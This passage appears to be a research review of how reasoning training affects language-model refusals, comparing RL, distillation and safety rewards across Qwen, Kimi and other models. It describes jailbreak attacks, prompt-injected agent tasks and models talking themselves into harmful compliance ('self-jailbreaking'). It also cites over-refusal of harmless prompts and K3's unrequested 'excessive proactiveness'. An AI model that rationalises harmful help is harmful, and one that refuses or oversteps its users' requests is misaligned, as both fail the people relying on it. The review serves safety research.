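Thinking makes some models safer and others less safe, so its effect must depend on something else, such as what the model does while it thinks. One plausible explanation is that thinking strengthens the influence of whatever rules a model has learned to consult. Deliberative alignment taught gpt-oss to recall OpenAI's safety rules in its chain of thought, so thinking gives it a chance to apply them. Qwen described no such training for the original Qwen3, and the reasoning training it did describe rewarded finding an answer.

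Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, sorted segments of the chain of thought into harmful content, refusals, neutral text and questions about whether the request is safe. These questions were common in safe responses and almost absent from unsafe ones. They were also the segments most likely to come directly before the first refusal.

That is only a correlation, but the team also changed the chain of thought directly, by inserting short safety reminders at points where the model gave one next word a very high probability. In a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the share of safe responses rose from 53% to 90% on JailbreakBench and from 45% to 90.5% on HarmBench, with no change to the weights. So the content of a chain of thought can strongly affect the answer. But an inserted reminder is also a new instruction, so the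 experiment doesn't show that models refuse because of the questions they generate unprompted in their chains of thought.

Gao and colleagues measured how often a model recognized the user's intent before moving to a safer alternative, and their results fit the same account. The Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B did this for 86% to 93% of requests, but the 235B model did so for only 71%. In its chain of thought, the 235B model often treated a malicious goal as a reasonable assumption. Its answers scored 21% of the maximum for harm, compared with 4% for the 32B model. Qwen put both models through the same four training stages, so the choice of stages doesn't explain the difference.

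A model has to learn what to do about a problem as well as how to recognize it. The *FlagEval Findings Report* found that R1's chain of thought showed awareness of possible controversy for every harmful prompt, but R1 complied with 30% of them. The amplification account would explain this if R1 had learned to notice sensitive subjects more reliably than it had learned to refuse, but that is a guess.

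Gemini 2.5 Flash fits this explanation less well, because a single set of learned rules should shift its responses to disguised and plain harmful requests in the same direction. Thinking may help a model see through a disguised request but also help it write a more useful answer to a plain one. Li and colleagues don't report what safety training Seed-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air had, so it is unclear why thinking helped those models.

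If the account is right, teaching Qwen3 to consult safety rules should remove or reverse the harm from thinking. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* comes close to testing this. After reinforcement learning with a safety reward, Qwen3-4B scored over 97 in both modes, so thinking doesn't prevent a Qwen3 model from being safe. But both scores are so near the maximum that they show little about whether thinking now helps.

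Another, simpler explanation for many of these results is that the two versions had different safety data. This is obvious for pairs like Ministral 3 and OLMo 3, but it can apply to a hybrid model too. The original Qwen3 learned its two modes from a mix of responses with and without a chain of thought. If most of the refusals in that mix had no chain of thought, the model would have learned to refuse mainly with thinking off, and the gap between its modes would reflect how Qwen distributed the examples. Qwen hasn't published how many of the refusals included a chain of thought. To rule this explanation out, researchers would have to train both versions themselves on the same safety examples.

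## Comparing reinforcement learning with imitation from the same starting model

Researchers can get closer to such a test by comparing copies of one public starting model trained in different ways. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, did this with models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They measured harmful compliance before and after training for eight models, six trained with reasoning reinforcement learning and two with supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning lowered the harmful compliance rate by 3.2 percentage points on average, while imitation raised it by 24.8 points.

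Those averages combine very different cases, so they may not apply to the released models. If they did, reinforcement learning could hardly explain why R1 and Qwen3 comply with so many harmful requests.

### What the averages combine

Cho and colleagues tested the models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets, including 1,000 from the broad BeaverTails collection. They used HarmBench's classifier to label each response as harmful or not. They trained three of the reinforcement learning models themselves and downloaded the other five models. The table gives rates over all 1,418 prompts, calculated from the paper's results for each dataset. The changes, calculated before rounding, are within 0.1 percentage points of both published averages.

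| Starting model | Training | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++ algorithm) | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO algorithm) | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
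| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker-32B) | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1-32B) | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

The fall in the reinforcement learning average comes entirely from the two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This mathematics model already complied with about 60% of the harmful requests, so there were few refusals for training to remove. In the other four runs, the rate rose by 2.4 points on average.

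Even the larger of the two falls is doubtful. On a second judge's harm scale of 0 to 4, that copy's score hardly changed, going from about 2.8 to 2.7. One of the paper's tables also lists the copy under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This is probably a mistake, because the text names Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the copy's scores on simple arithmetic problems are close to that model's. But if the table were right, this run would have raised harmful compliance by about 25 points.

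Cho and colleagues also ran a statistical test on all six reinforcement learning runs together and found no sign of a rise. This pooled test can't rule out rises in individual runs, because the falls in the mathematics model cancel out the rises elsewhere.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the most informative starting model because it complied least to begin with and is the only one that went through both kinds of training. After reinforcement learning, its compliance rate on BeaverTails rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, a difference nearly four times its standard error. The second judge also rated its BeaverTails answers as more harmful after this training. Its compliance rate on the other 418 prompts stayed about the same, so the loss of refusals appeared only on BeaverTails.

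Imitation did much more damage to the same model than reinforcement learning did, and chance can't explain the gap. But the two methods changed the model's reasoning by very different amounts. Reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 16.7%, which is one more problem out of 30, while the imitation models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. Training that barely changes a model's reasoning probably won't change its refusals much either.

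There is a likely reason for the small gain. According to the paper's text, the training problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the 32B model already solved 95.5% of GSM8K's test problems. GRPO, the algorithm in this run, scores each answer against the others in its group, so a problem that the model gets right every time teaches it nothing. (An appendix names a harder set, MATH, on which the model still had more to learn.)

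Reinforcement learning greatly improved some models. For instance, it raised the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 0.3% to 15.6%. But those runs began from pretrained models, which had no safety training to lose. The study reports no run in which reinforcement learning greatly improved the reasoning of a model that already reliably refused harmful requests, which is the case that matters for the causal question.

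A fairer test would compare the reinforcement learning model with a copy of the imitation model saved at the point in training where it had gained the same amount in mathematics. It would also need a longer training run, because Cho and colleagues stopped early, whereas Qwen's reinforcement learning raised its largest Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2024 by 15 points.

The test conditions may also have exaggerated the difference. Every model got the same prompt, which asked it to think step by step and left out Qwen's chat format. The paper doesn't specify whether the classifier read the chain of thought. If it did, the imitation models would look worse because their chains of thought are much longer.

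### Why reinforcement learning might leave refusals alone

Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that reinforcement learning should preserve safety. They assume that a model begins each response by choosing a path, roughly a way of responding, such as refusing or working through the request step by step. In the starting model, path *r* has probability *p*(*r*). Each path has a fixed chance of earning the reward, *g*(*r*), and a fixed chance of being safe, *s*(*r*).

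Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the number β sets how heavily the penalty counts. For any one prompt, the best possible result gives each path the probability

$$p^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{\sum_{r'}p(r')\,e^{g(r')/\beta}}$$

Training multiplies the probability of each path by a factor that grows with its chance of success, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. No path appears that the model didn't already have. The resulting change in expected safety is

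$$\mathbb{E}^*[s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\frac{\text{Cov}\!\left(s,\,e^{g/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{g/\beta}\right]}$$

where 𝔼* is the average after training, and 𝔼 and Cov are the average and covariance in the starting model. If the successful paths are no safer or less safe than the others, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same however much the model improves.

As an example of safety and success being related, suppose a model has two equally likely paths, one that always succeeds and is safe 60% of the time, and another that always fails but is always safe. Expected safety starts at 0.80. With β at 1, the successful path gets a weight of *e*, about 2.72, and the other a weight of 1, so the successful path's probability rises to 2.72/3.72, or 73%. Expected safety then falls to 0.73 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 1.0, or about 0.71.

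| | Probability of the successful path | Expected safety | Largest change the worst-case bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 0.80 | – |
| β = 1 | 73% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| β = 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from another of the paper's results, which limits how far safety can move when it is related to success:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}^*[s]-\mathbb{E}[s]\right|\le\sqrt{\chi^2(p^*\,\|\,p)}$$

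Here χ² measures how much the new path probabilities differ from the old ones. Safety runs from 0 to 1, so a bound of 1.00 rules nothing out. If the only successful path had started with a probability of 10%, a very small β would make the bound 3. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for their 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B one, so the bound is almost uninformative for their own runs.

### What the theory leaves out

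The biggest gap in the argument is that it treats each prompt separately. Nearly every path on a mathematics problem is safe, so the theory correctly predicts that safety won't change on those problems. The concern is how the model will respond to harmful requests, which aren't in the training data. Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward is zero outside the target task, which would leave nothing to reweight for harmful requests.

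But the training objective doesn't keep the model's behaviour the same on harmful requests either, because the penalty for drifting is calculated only on the training prompts. The same weights produce the responses to both kinds of prompt, so an update that makes the model more inclined to work through an equation might also make it more inclined to work through a harmful request. The erosion explanation proposes this spillover, and the theorem doesn't account for it.

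The formula also describes a model that has reached the best possible result for its training objective. Cho and colleagues' models probably hadn't, so their small changes in harmful compliance don't confirm the theory. The formula applies even less directly to R1, because DeepSeek kept replacing the reference model that the penalty uses. Each replacement would have reset even a useful limit on drift.

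In theory, reinforcement learning might be gentler than imitation because it makes some of a model's existing ways of responding more likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards another model's text. Jia and colleagues cite separate work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which found that reinforcement learning makes a model forget less of what it knew.

In the figures from Latif and colleagues, the safety of OLMo 3 Think also changed little between supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning. This is only weak evidence, because preference training came between those two points and might have hidden a larger effect from reinforcement learning.

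### How imitating long reasoning affects refusals

The evidence that imitation weakens refusals is stronger. *Open Thoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of reasoning examples, each larger than the last, and published the data. It tested each model on 400 HarmBench requests and on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | HarmBench, harmful | XSTest, over-refusal |
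|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 15.0% | 14.5% | 4.4% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 36.8% | 4.4% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | About 1 million | 60.7% | 42.8% | 2.4% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 55.5% | 5.6% |

These harmful rates are conservative because Guha and colleagues counted only answers that the judge gave the highest harm score, 5 out of 5. Over-refusal changed by only a few prompts, and the starting model refused so few that there was little room for improvement.

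Harmful compliance rises with each model, which Guha and colleagues see as a clear trade-off between reasoning ability and safety. But each model also differs from the last in its training questions, and the third learned from QwQ-32B's reasoning instead of DeepSeek-R1's. It is therefore uncertain whether the quantity of reasoning data caused the rise.

Other results suggest that the quantity of reasoning data isn't the main factor. Cho and colleagues tested OpenThinker-32B, which learned from the same 114,000 examples as OpenThinker-7B, and its harmful compliance rose by 15.2 points. The rate rose by 34.3 points for s1.1-32B, which started from the same model as OpenThinker-32B but learned from only about 1,000 examples. A smaller dataset can evidently do more damage than a larger one, though nobody has established which difference between the two datasets matters.

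The most dramatic case is the 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. Li and colleagues compared its attack success rate of 58.6% with 7.9% for Llama-3.1, but the distilled model started from Llama-3.3. The difference between the two Llama releases probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap, but finding out how much distillation caused would require running the same attack on Llama-3.3.

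Distillation doesn't always produce a less safe model. DeepSeek also distilled R1-0528 into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When Li and colleagues attacked it by adding text to the request, 7.5% of its final answers on SORRY-Bench were unsafe, compared with 12.6% for Qwen's own Qwen3-8B. Under a stronger attack, DeepSeek's model did worse, with 22.5% unsafe compared with 17.8% for Qwen's. But Qwen had trained Qwen3-8B by distillation too, so these results don't show how distillation affects a model that hasn't been through it.

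None of these studies included a control in which a copy of the starting model gets the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary harmless text. Earlier research by Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even when the data has nothing to do with reasoning, so some of the damage may come from supervised fine-tuning of any kind.

### Models that reason themselves out of refusing

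Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found even larger losses and offer an explanation. They gave reasoning models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, undisguised. The starting models complied less than 5% of the time, but after reasoning training on subjects such as mathematics and code, they complied 60% to 95% of the time.

The scoring rule makes these rates high. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Yong and Bach counted everything above 1 as harmful, including mostly unhelpful answers with a single useful detail. They also fixed the chain of thought at 500 tokens, far fewer than these models use on a hard mathematics problem. But the same rule and limit can't explain why the reasoning models did so much worse than their starting models.

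Many of the models' own reasoning seemed to lead them to comply with harmful requests, which Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, a model might assume without evidence that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defences. Other models assumed that the request was hypothetical or for a story. Sentences containing such assumptions appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful responses, depending on the model.

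The models usually detected that the requests were harmful. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought included a statement that the request was harmful, followed by an excuse for complying. When asked directly, the models also classified 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT requests as unsafe.

Yong and Bach tested whether these excuses influence what the model does next, using s1.1-7B, an existing model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples. They identified one pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies compliance and another that accompanies perceiving a request as harmful. In 102 chains of thought, they measured both patterns after an excuse, then had the model write a different sentence in its place and measured them again. The excuses raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9, while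 the replacement sentences changed both by 0.2 or less. Artificially strengthening the harm pattern after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

Excuses account for only part of the problem. By the same internal measure, s1.1-7B was already much more inclined to comply than its starting model at the end of the user's request, before it had written any reasoning. The judge also found no excuse in 40% to 80% of harmful responses. Yong and Bach contrast self-jailbreaking with ordinary forgetting, in which training overwrites a model's refusals, but a model could lose its refusals and still identify harmful requests, so both processes may contribute.

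### Whether this contradicts the reinforcement learning results

Yong and Bach write that self-jailbreaking appears whether a model learned by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. That seems to contradict Cho and colleagues, but there is little evidence for the claim about reinforcement learning alone. Their list of models has only two in that category:

- Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B had already learned from R1's reasoning before its reinforcement learning began, as a footnote explains. Yong and Bach compared it with a model from before both steps, so the imitation could have caused the loss.
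- For UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, they give the starting model only as "Qwen3". If that was the pretrained version, it had no safety training to lose. If it was the finished version, Qwen had already trained it on long reasoning by distillation.

The results for s1.1 are much clearer, because its starting model refused well and it was trained only by imitation. Cho and colleagues found the largest rise in harmful compliance in the 32B version of the same model, so the two studies agree about imitation. They differ on reinforcement learning. One study used short runs that barely improved the models that refused well, and the other used unsuitable starting models. Neither tested a long reinforcement learning run on a model that refuses well.

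To test a remedy, Yong and Bach also retrained s1.1-7B from its original starting model, adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 reasoning examples. The table gives the harmful compliance rate on StrongREJECT and the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests. The second pair of models started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| Model | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
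|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 80.2% | 90.7% |
| With 50 safety examples | 4.9% | 19.7% |
| Llama 8B trained on the same reasoning data | 81.7% | 94.1% |
| With 50 safety examples | 8.1% | 24.6% |

The retrained Qwen model did as well as before on mathematics and science questions. It still made excuses in about 37% of its safe responses but refused anyway. Training the Llama model on all 1,000 safety examples gave similar results on both benchmarks, so making these models withstand more jailbreaks would probably require different examples, such as disguised requests.

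This result fits the repair explanation well. Imitating long reasoning severely eroded refusals in these models, and a developer could have prevented most of the loss on plain requests with just fifty examples. It also suggests why Phi-4-reasoning, whose training mix included safety examples, did only slightly worse than Phi-4 in Microsoft's safety test. But fifty examples were about 5% of the data here, so a developer with over a million reasoning examples might need many more. Some of the improvement could also come from over-refusal, which wasn't among Yong and Bach's main tests.

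### Using reinforcement learning to teach refusals

Reinforcement learning can also make a model safer if the reward covers safety. Jia and colleagues compared the two methods on the STAR-1 safety prompts. For reinforcement learning, they used REINFORCE++, as Cho and colleagues did in one of their mathematics runs, but rewarded responses using a model trained on people's preferences. On AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, higher scores mean safer responses.

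| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, AttaQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Imitation, SafeChain examples | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Imitation, STAR-1 examples | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Reinforcement learning did slightly better than imitation on the same prompts, but the choice of examples mattered far more. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate SafeChain's examples, which are meant to improve safety, made it much less safe. Like the distilled model, Qwen3-8B kept most of its reasoning ability under reinforcement learning, although it lost about one point on graduate-level science questions.

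Jia and colleagues also measured how uncertain the distilled model was about its next word at moments of reflection, such as after "wait" or "but". On harmful prompts, reinforcement learning cut this uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.09, and imitation cut it to 0.12. On mathematics problems, it fell from 3.12 to 3.00 after reinforcement learning and to 2.73 after imitation. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more decisive about harmful requests while only slightly reducing how much it explores mathematics problems. The largest model in the study has 8 billion parameters, and Jia and colleagues didn't test targeted attacks.

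Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, applied safety rewards to models of up to 671 billion parameters, including the full DeepSeek-R1. They first fine-tuned each model on a small set of worked safety examples, so their results don't come from reinforcement learning alone. Then GPT-4o judged the responses to harmful prompts on four points, and the reward added them together:

1. The chain of thought assesses whether the request is safe.
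2. Neither the chain of thought nor the answer contains harmful content.
3. The answer agrees with the safety assessment.
4. The answer offers constructive advice as well as a clear refusal.

Each step's contribution varied by model. For a 7B distillation of R1, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 49.7 after the initial fine-tuning and to 92.8 after reinforcement learning. For a 1.5B version, fine-tuning raised the score from 31.0 to 72.5, and reinforcement learning added only another 10 points.

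Before training, the full R1 gave safe answers to 94.6% of requests on BSA, a benchmark that scores both the reasoning and the answer. Training raised this to 98.8%. The share of responses with sound safety reasoning rose much more, from 38.0% to 73.0%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. A very large reasoning model can therefore become considerably safer late in its development without losing much knowledge.

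Sun and colleagues also address the spillover that Cho and colleagues' theory leaves out. At each step they calculate *g*ₛ, the update that would most improve safety, and *g*ᵣ, the one that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, a safety update makes the model worse at reasoning. Sun and colleagues then remove the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s-\frac{\min(0,\,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

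For example, in a model with only two weights, *g*ₛ might be (3, −4) and *g*ᵣ might be (0, 1). The safety update would push the second weight in the wrong direction for reasoning, so the correction changes the update to (3, 0). Likewise, a mathematics update weakens safety whenever the two directions conflict, even if the training data contains no harmful requests. Measuring how often this happens during reasoning training would directly test the erosion explanation.

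The correction made little visible difference in practice. The 7B model scored 93.1% on a set of 500 mathematics problems with it and 90.6% without it, a gap that could be due to chance.

Developers have started to use safety and reasoning rewards in the same training stage. The reinforcement learning for *Youtu-LLM* (2025), a small language model, combines mathematics problems with a reward model trained on harmful and misleading instructions. It favours informative guidance over flat refusal.

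The main drawback of safety rewards is over-refusal. Sun and colleagues first trained the 7B model without a reward for answering harmless prompts, then trained it again with one. Here, *J* is the safety score minus the over-refusal rate.

| 7B model | Safety score | Over-refusal | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 51.7% | 4.7% | 0.47 |
| Safety rewards only | 99.0% | 47.7% | 0.51 |
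| With rewards for answering harmless prompts | 96.1% | 22.3% | 0.74 |

With safety rewards alone, the model became almost perfectly safe but refused nearly half of the harmless prompts, so *J* hardly improved. Qwen had the same problem when it rewarded Qwen3-4B only for safety. Rewarding helpful answers as well gave a much better balance, but the model still refused almost five times as many harmless prompts as before the safety training, so Sun and colleagues' description of the result as "minimal over-refusal" is too generous.

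## Following one developer across successive releases

None of those experiments gave a long course of reinforcement learning to a model that already refused well. Developers come closer to doing this each time they release a stronger reasoning model. If reasoning training itself makes models unsafe, a developer's models should comply with more harmful requests as it adds more of that training. Alibaba and Moonshot have each released several generations of open-weight models since the start of 2025, and refusals mostly improved or stayed level in both series.

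Comparing releases from one developer removes some differences, such as the company's policies and the main language of its staff. The developer's safety training can still change between releases, and neither company publishes enough to show by how much.

### Alibaba's Qwen models

Li and colleagues tested Alibaba's models from Qwen2.5 (September 2024) to Qwen3-Next (September 2025). They found the releases from July and September 2025 much safer than both Qwen2.5 and the first Qwen3 models. The table covers only the later models because Qwen2.5 has no thinking mode. It gives the share of SORRY-Bench prompts that led to unsafe text under two of the added attacks, first counting only final answers and then including the chain of thought.

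| Model | Release | Milder attack, answer | Milder attack, either | Stronger attack, answer | Stronger attack, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking on | April 2025 | 10.2% | 16.8% | 13.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | July 2025 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | September 2025 | 4.2% | 5.8% | 7.4% | 10.5% |

The first two rows are the best comparison because the models are the same size. Under the milder attack, the July model gave unsafe answers less than a sixth as often as the April one, but under the stronger attack it still gave them about three-fifths as often.

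Qwen3-Next did worse than the July model under the milder attack, so safety didn't improve steadily. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found a similar pattern in Google's open-weight Gemma models, where four successive generations failed to refuse 59.4%, 45.5%, 68.7% and 33.9% of adversarial requests. Comparing only the second and third generations would suggest that Google's models were getting worse.

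Li and colleagues used Alibaba's own classifier as the judge, which is a bigger concern here than in a comparison between developers. If Alibaba trained its newer models to meet that classifier's standard, their scores would improve more with this judge than with others. But the FlagEval team used a different judge and found a similar improvement in the largest Qwen3 model. Its jailbreak success rate fell from 63.5% in the original release to 17.7% in the July update with thinking, and from 56.2% to 12.5% without it.

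Those two falls are nearly equal, at 46 and 44 percentage points. Alibaba's changes seem to have helped the version without long reasoning about as much as the reasoning version, which suggests a shared cause such as better safety data. The results on plain requests are harder to interpret because the team's two judges disagreed about the July reasoning model.

Li and colleagues suggest that the improvement may reflect a greater commitment to safety at Qwen, but they infer this from the test results. The Qwen3Guard report, which describes using safety rewards successfully on Qwen3-4B, is the closest Alibaba comes to an explanation. Alibaba evidently had an effective method in 2025, but the report doesn't establish that Alibaba used it on the July or September models.

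Li and colleagues don't compare how much reasoning training these models had, either, so the sequence tests the erosion explanation only if Alibaba kept adding more of it. It probably did, since Qwen lists "reinforcement learning scale" among the advances in Qwen3.5, one of its 2026 generations.

The improvement continued in 2026, at least for coding agents. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that Qwen3.8-27B did better than the earlier Qwen3.5-27B across 812 combinations of a task and an agent framework, with four runs of each. It compared the models only on combinations that both were capable enough to handle, so incompetence is unlikely to explain the newer model's better result.

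| Combinations with harm in at least one run | Number |
|---|---|
| Both models | 388 |
| Qwen3.5 only | 310 |
| Qwen3.8 only | 5 |
| Neither model | 109 |

In total, Qwen3.5 did harm in 698 combinations (86%) and Qwen3.8 in 393 (48%). Where both did harm, Qwen3.8 did so in 76.2% of runs on average, compared with 96.1% for Qwen3.5.

Anthropic's closed Claude Opus models improved similarly on the same benchmark, from doing harm in 56% of combinations with version 4.6 to 25% with version 4.8. Some of Alibaba's improvement may therefore be part of a wider trend, and according to the paper, its comparisons don't isolate the effect of training. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max still refused or redirected fewer harmful requests than the older gpt-oss-120b in Reflection's test.

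Outsiders will find it harder to follow Alibaba's flagship models from now on. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company kept the weights of Qwen4-Max, its November flagship, closed, unlike those of earlier flagships. Testers can reach the model only through an online service, where a filter might cause some of the refusals.

Alibaba is still releasing smaller models openly. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports the release of a model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. Users can switch its reasoning off or choose among four levels of effort. The article covers the model's design and its training for coding and knowledge work, but doesn't mention safety training. The model is close in size to the two 30B models in the first table, so running the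 same SORRY-Bench test on it would extend that comparison by more than a year.

### Moonshot's Kimi models

Moonshot also used more reinforcement learning in its models over time. K2's technical report describes a joint reinforcement learning stage in which the model learned from real and simulated environments (Moonshot AI). K2 Thinking added the long chain of thought, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on text and images together. The clearest increase came in October 2026 with K3.1 Pro, which Kimi's launch post describes as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", used for reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains.

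The outside tests are a patchwork:

| Model | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K2, 0905 update | Holistic AI | 81% of responses safe; 42% of jailbreaks resisted |
| K2.5 | Cartagena and Teixeira | No forbidden tool call in 30% of runs |
| K2.6 | Reflection | 72.4% of harmful requests refused or redirected |
| K3 | Reflection | 74.7% of harmful requests refused or redirected |
| K3.1 Pro | FAR.AI | Complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks |

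The security company SplxAI also judged the first K2 not ready for safe deployment, even with a strengthened system message. The company sells this kind of testing, so its verdict is weak evidence. Comparing K2 with K2 Thinking would be especially useful because the later model added long reasoning, but Holistic AI tested only K2 and Reflection tested neither.

Only the results for K2.6 and K3 come from the same test. K3's refusal rate was 2.3 points higher, with a margin of error of roughly 3.7 points on the difference. K3 may be no safer than K2.6, but its refusal rate is unlikely to be more than about 1.5 points lower. K3 is also a new and much larger model, so the two differ in more than the amount of reasoning training.

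A higher refusal rate isn't always an improvement, as K2.6's needless refusals of ordinary biology requests show. K3 doesn't seem to have this problem when it works as an agent. In the *K2-Horizon* tests, it refused none of 57 harmless tasks, although with so few tasks the true rate could still be as high as 6%. It did much worse when harmful instructions were planted in the material it was working with, fully refusing only 6 of 40 such tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did no better.

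Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model's launch post, describes no safety training but warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when it meets a small problem or an unclear request. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks. This is different from helping with a harmful request, but it is an example of capability training changing a model's behavior in a way the developer didn't want. Under the erosion explanation, capability training has a similar side effect on refusals.

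### The UK and US assessment of Kimi K3

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested K3's hacking abilities in July 2026. According to their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) or to carry out offensive cyber operations.

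K3 was willing to try these tasks but did much worse than the best American models. One test used 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

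The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't mean K3 could break into a well-protected company.

The finding about safeguards is serious, but the institutes didn't report how many requests K3 refused or test an earlier Kimi model in the same way, so the assessment can't show whether K3 was more compliant than K2.6. It also can't show that K3 was more compliant than the American closed models, because the institutes disabled those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities. Security researchers also develop exploits for legitimate reasons, so a model might do this work in a benchmark and still refuse someone who plainly asks for help attacking a hospital.

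In November, FAR.AI reported that K3.1 Pro refused nearly all direct requests. This doesn't prove that Moonshot fixed the weakness the institutes had found in K3, because they tested K3 on agent tasks, and models often refuse less when they have tools. FAR.AI's *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* also found that the refusals were easy to bypass.

### What rising refusals can reveal about the cause

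The step from K3 to K3.1 Pro is the most informative one in either series because Moonshot built the second model by training the first one further. The equation from the first section therefore applies with K3 as the starting model:

$$c_{3.1} = c_3 + E - R$$

Here *c*₃ and *c*₃.₁ are the two models' harmful compliance rates, and *E* and *R* now cover only the training Moonshot added after K3. FAR.AI reports a *c*₃.₁ of 0.3% on direct requests. It doesn't report *c*₃ for the same requests, but *c*₃ can't be below zero, so compliance with them can't have risen by more than 0.3 percentage points.

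That is hard to reconcile with the strong erosion explanation, under which safety training never makes up for the damage. A developer can add a lot of reinforcement learning and still release a model that refuses nearly all direct requests about extreme harms. Alibaba's series is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because its reasoning training is harder to track.

We can infer almost nothing about *E* itself from this result. Suppose K3 had complied with 20% of FAR.AI's requests. The fall to 0.3% could mean that reasoning training did no damage and safety training removed 19.7 points, as in the choice explanation. It could equally mean that reasoning training added 30 points and safety training removed 49.7, as in the repair explanation. To tell these apart, we'd need to know how much safety work Moonshot added. Moonshot included safety tasks in K2's reinforcement learning, so the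 "hundreds of domains" for K3.1 Pro may include safety too. If so, the same training stage could have both weakened and strengthened refusals.

Distillation is another possible cause. Phi-4-reasoning learned some of its refusals from responses written by OpenAI's o3-mini. If Alibaba or Moonshot trained on another developer's responses to harmful requests, their models could have learned that developer's refusals the same way. The Decoder's headline mentions distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness in hacking, but that is not evidence that K3 acquired refusals this way. If it did, its refusals would come more from the other developer's safety work than from Moonshot's.

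Better disclosure could settle some of this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for developers that covers whether they retested safety after distillation, examined the influence of an earlier model's safety training, and compared the result with the base model. For K3.1 Pro, the most useful addition would be K3's score on the same requests.

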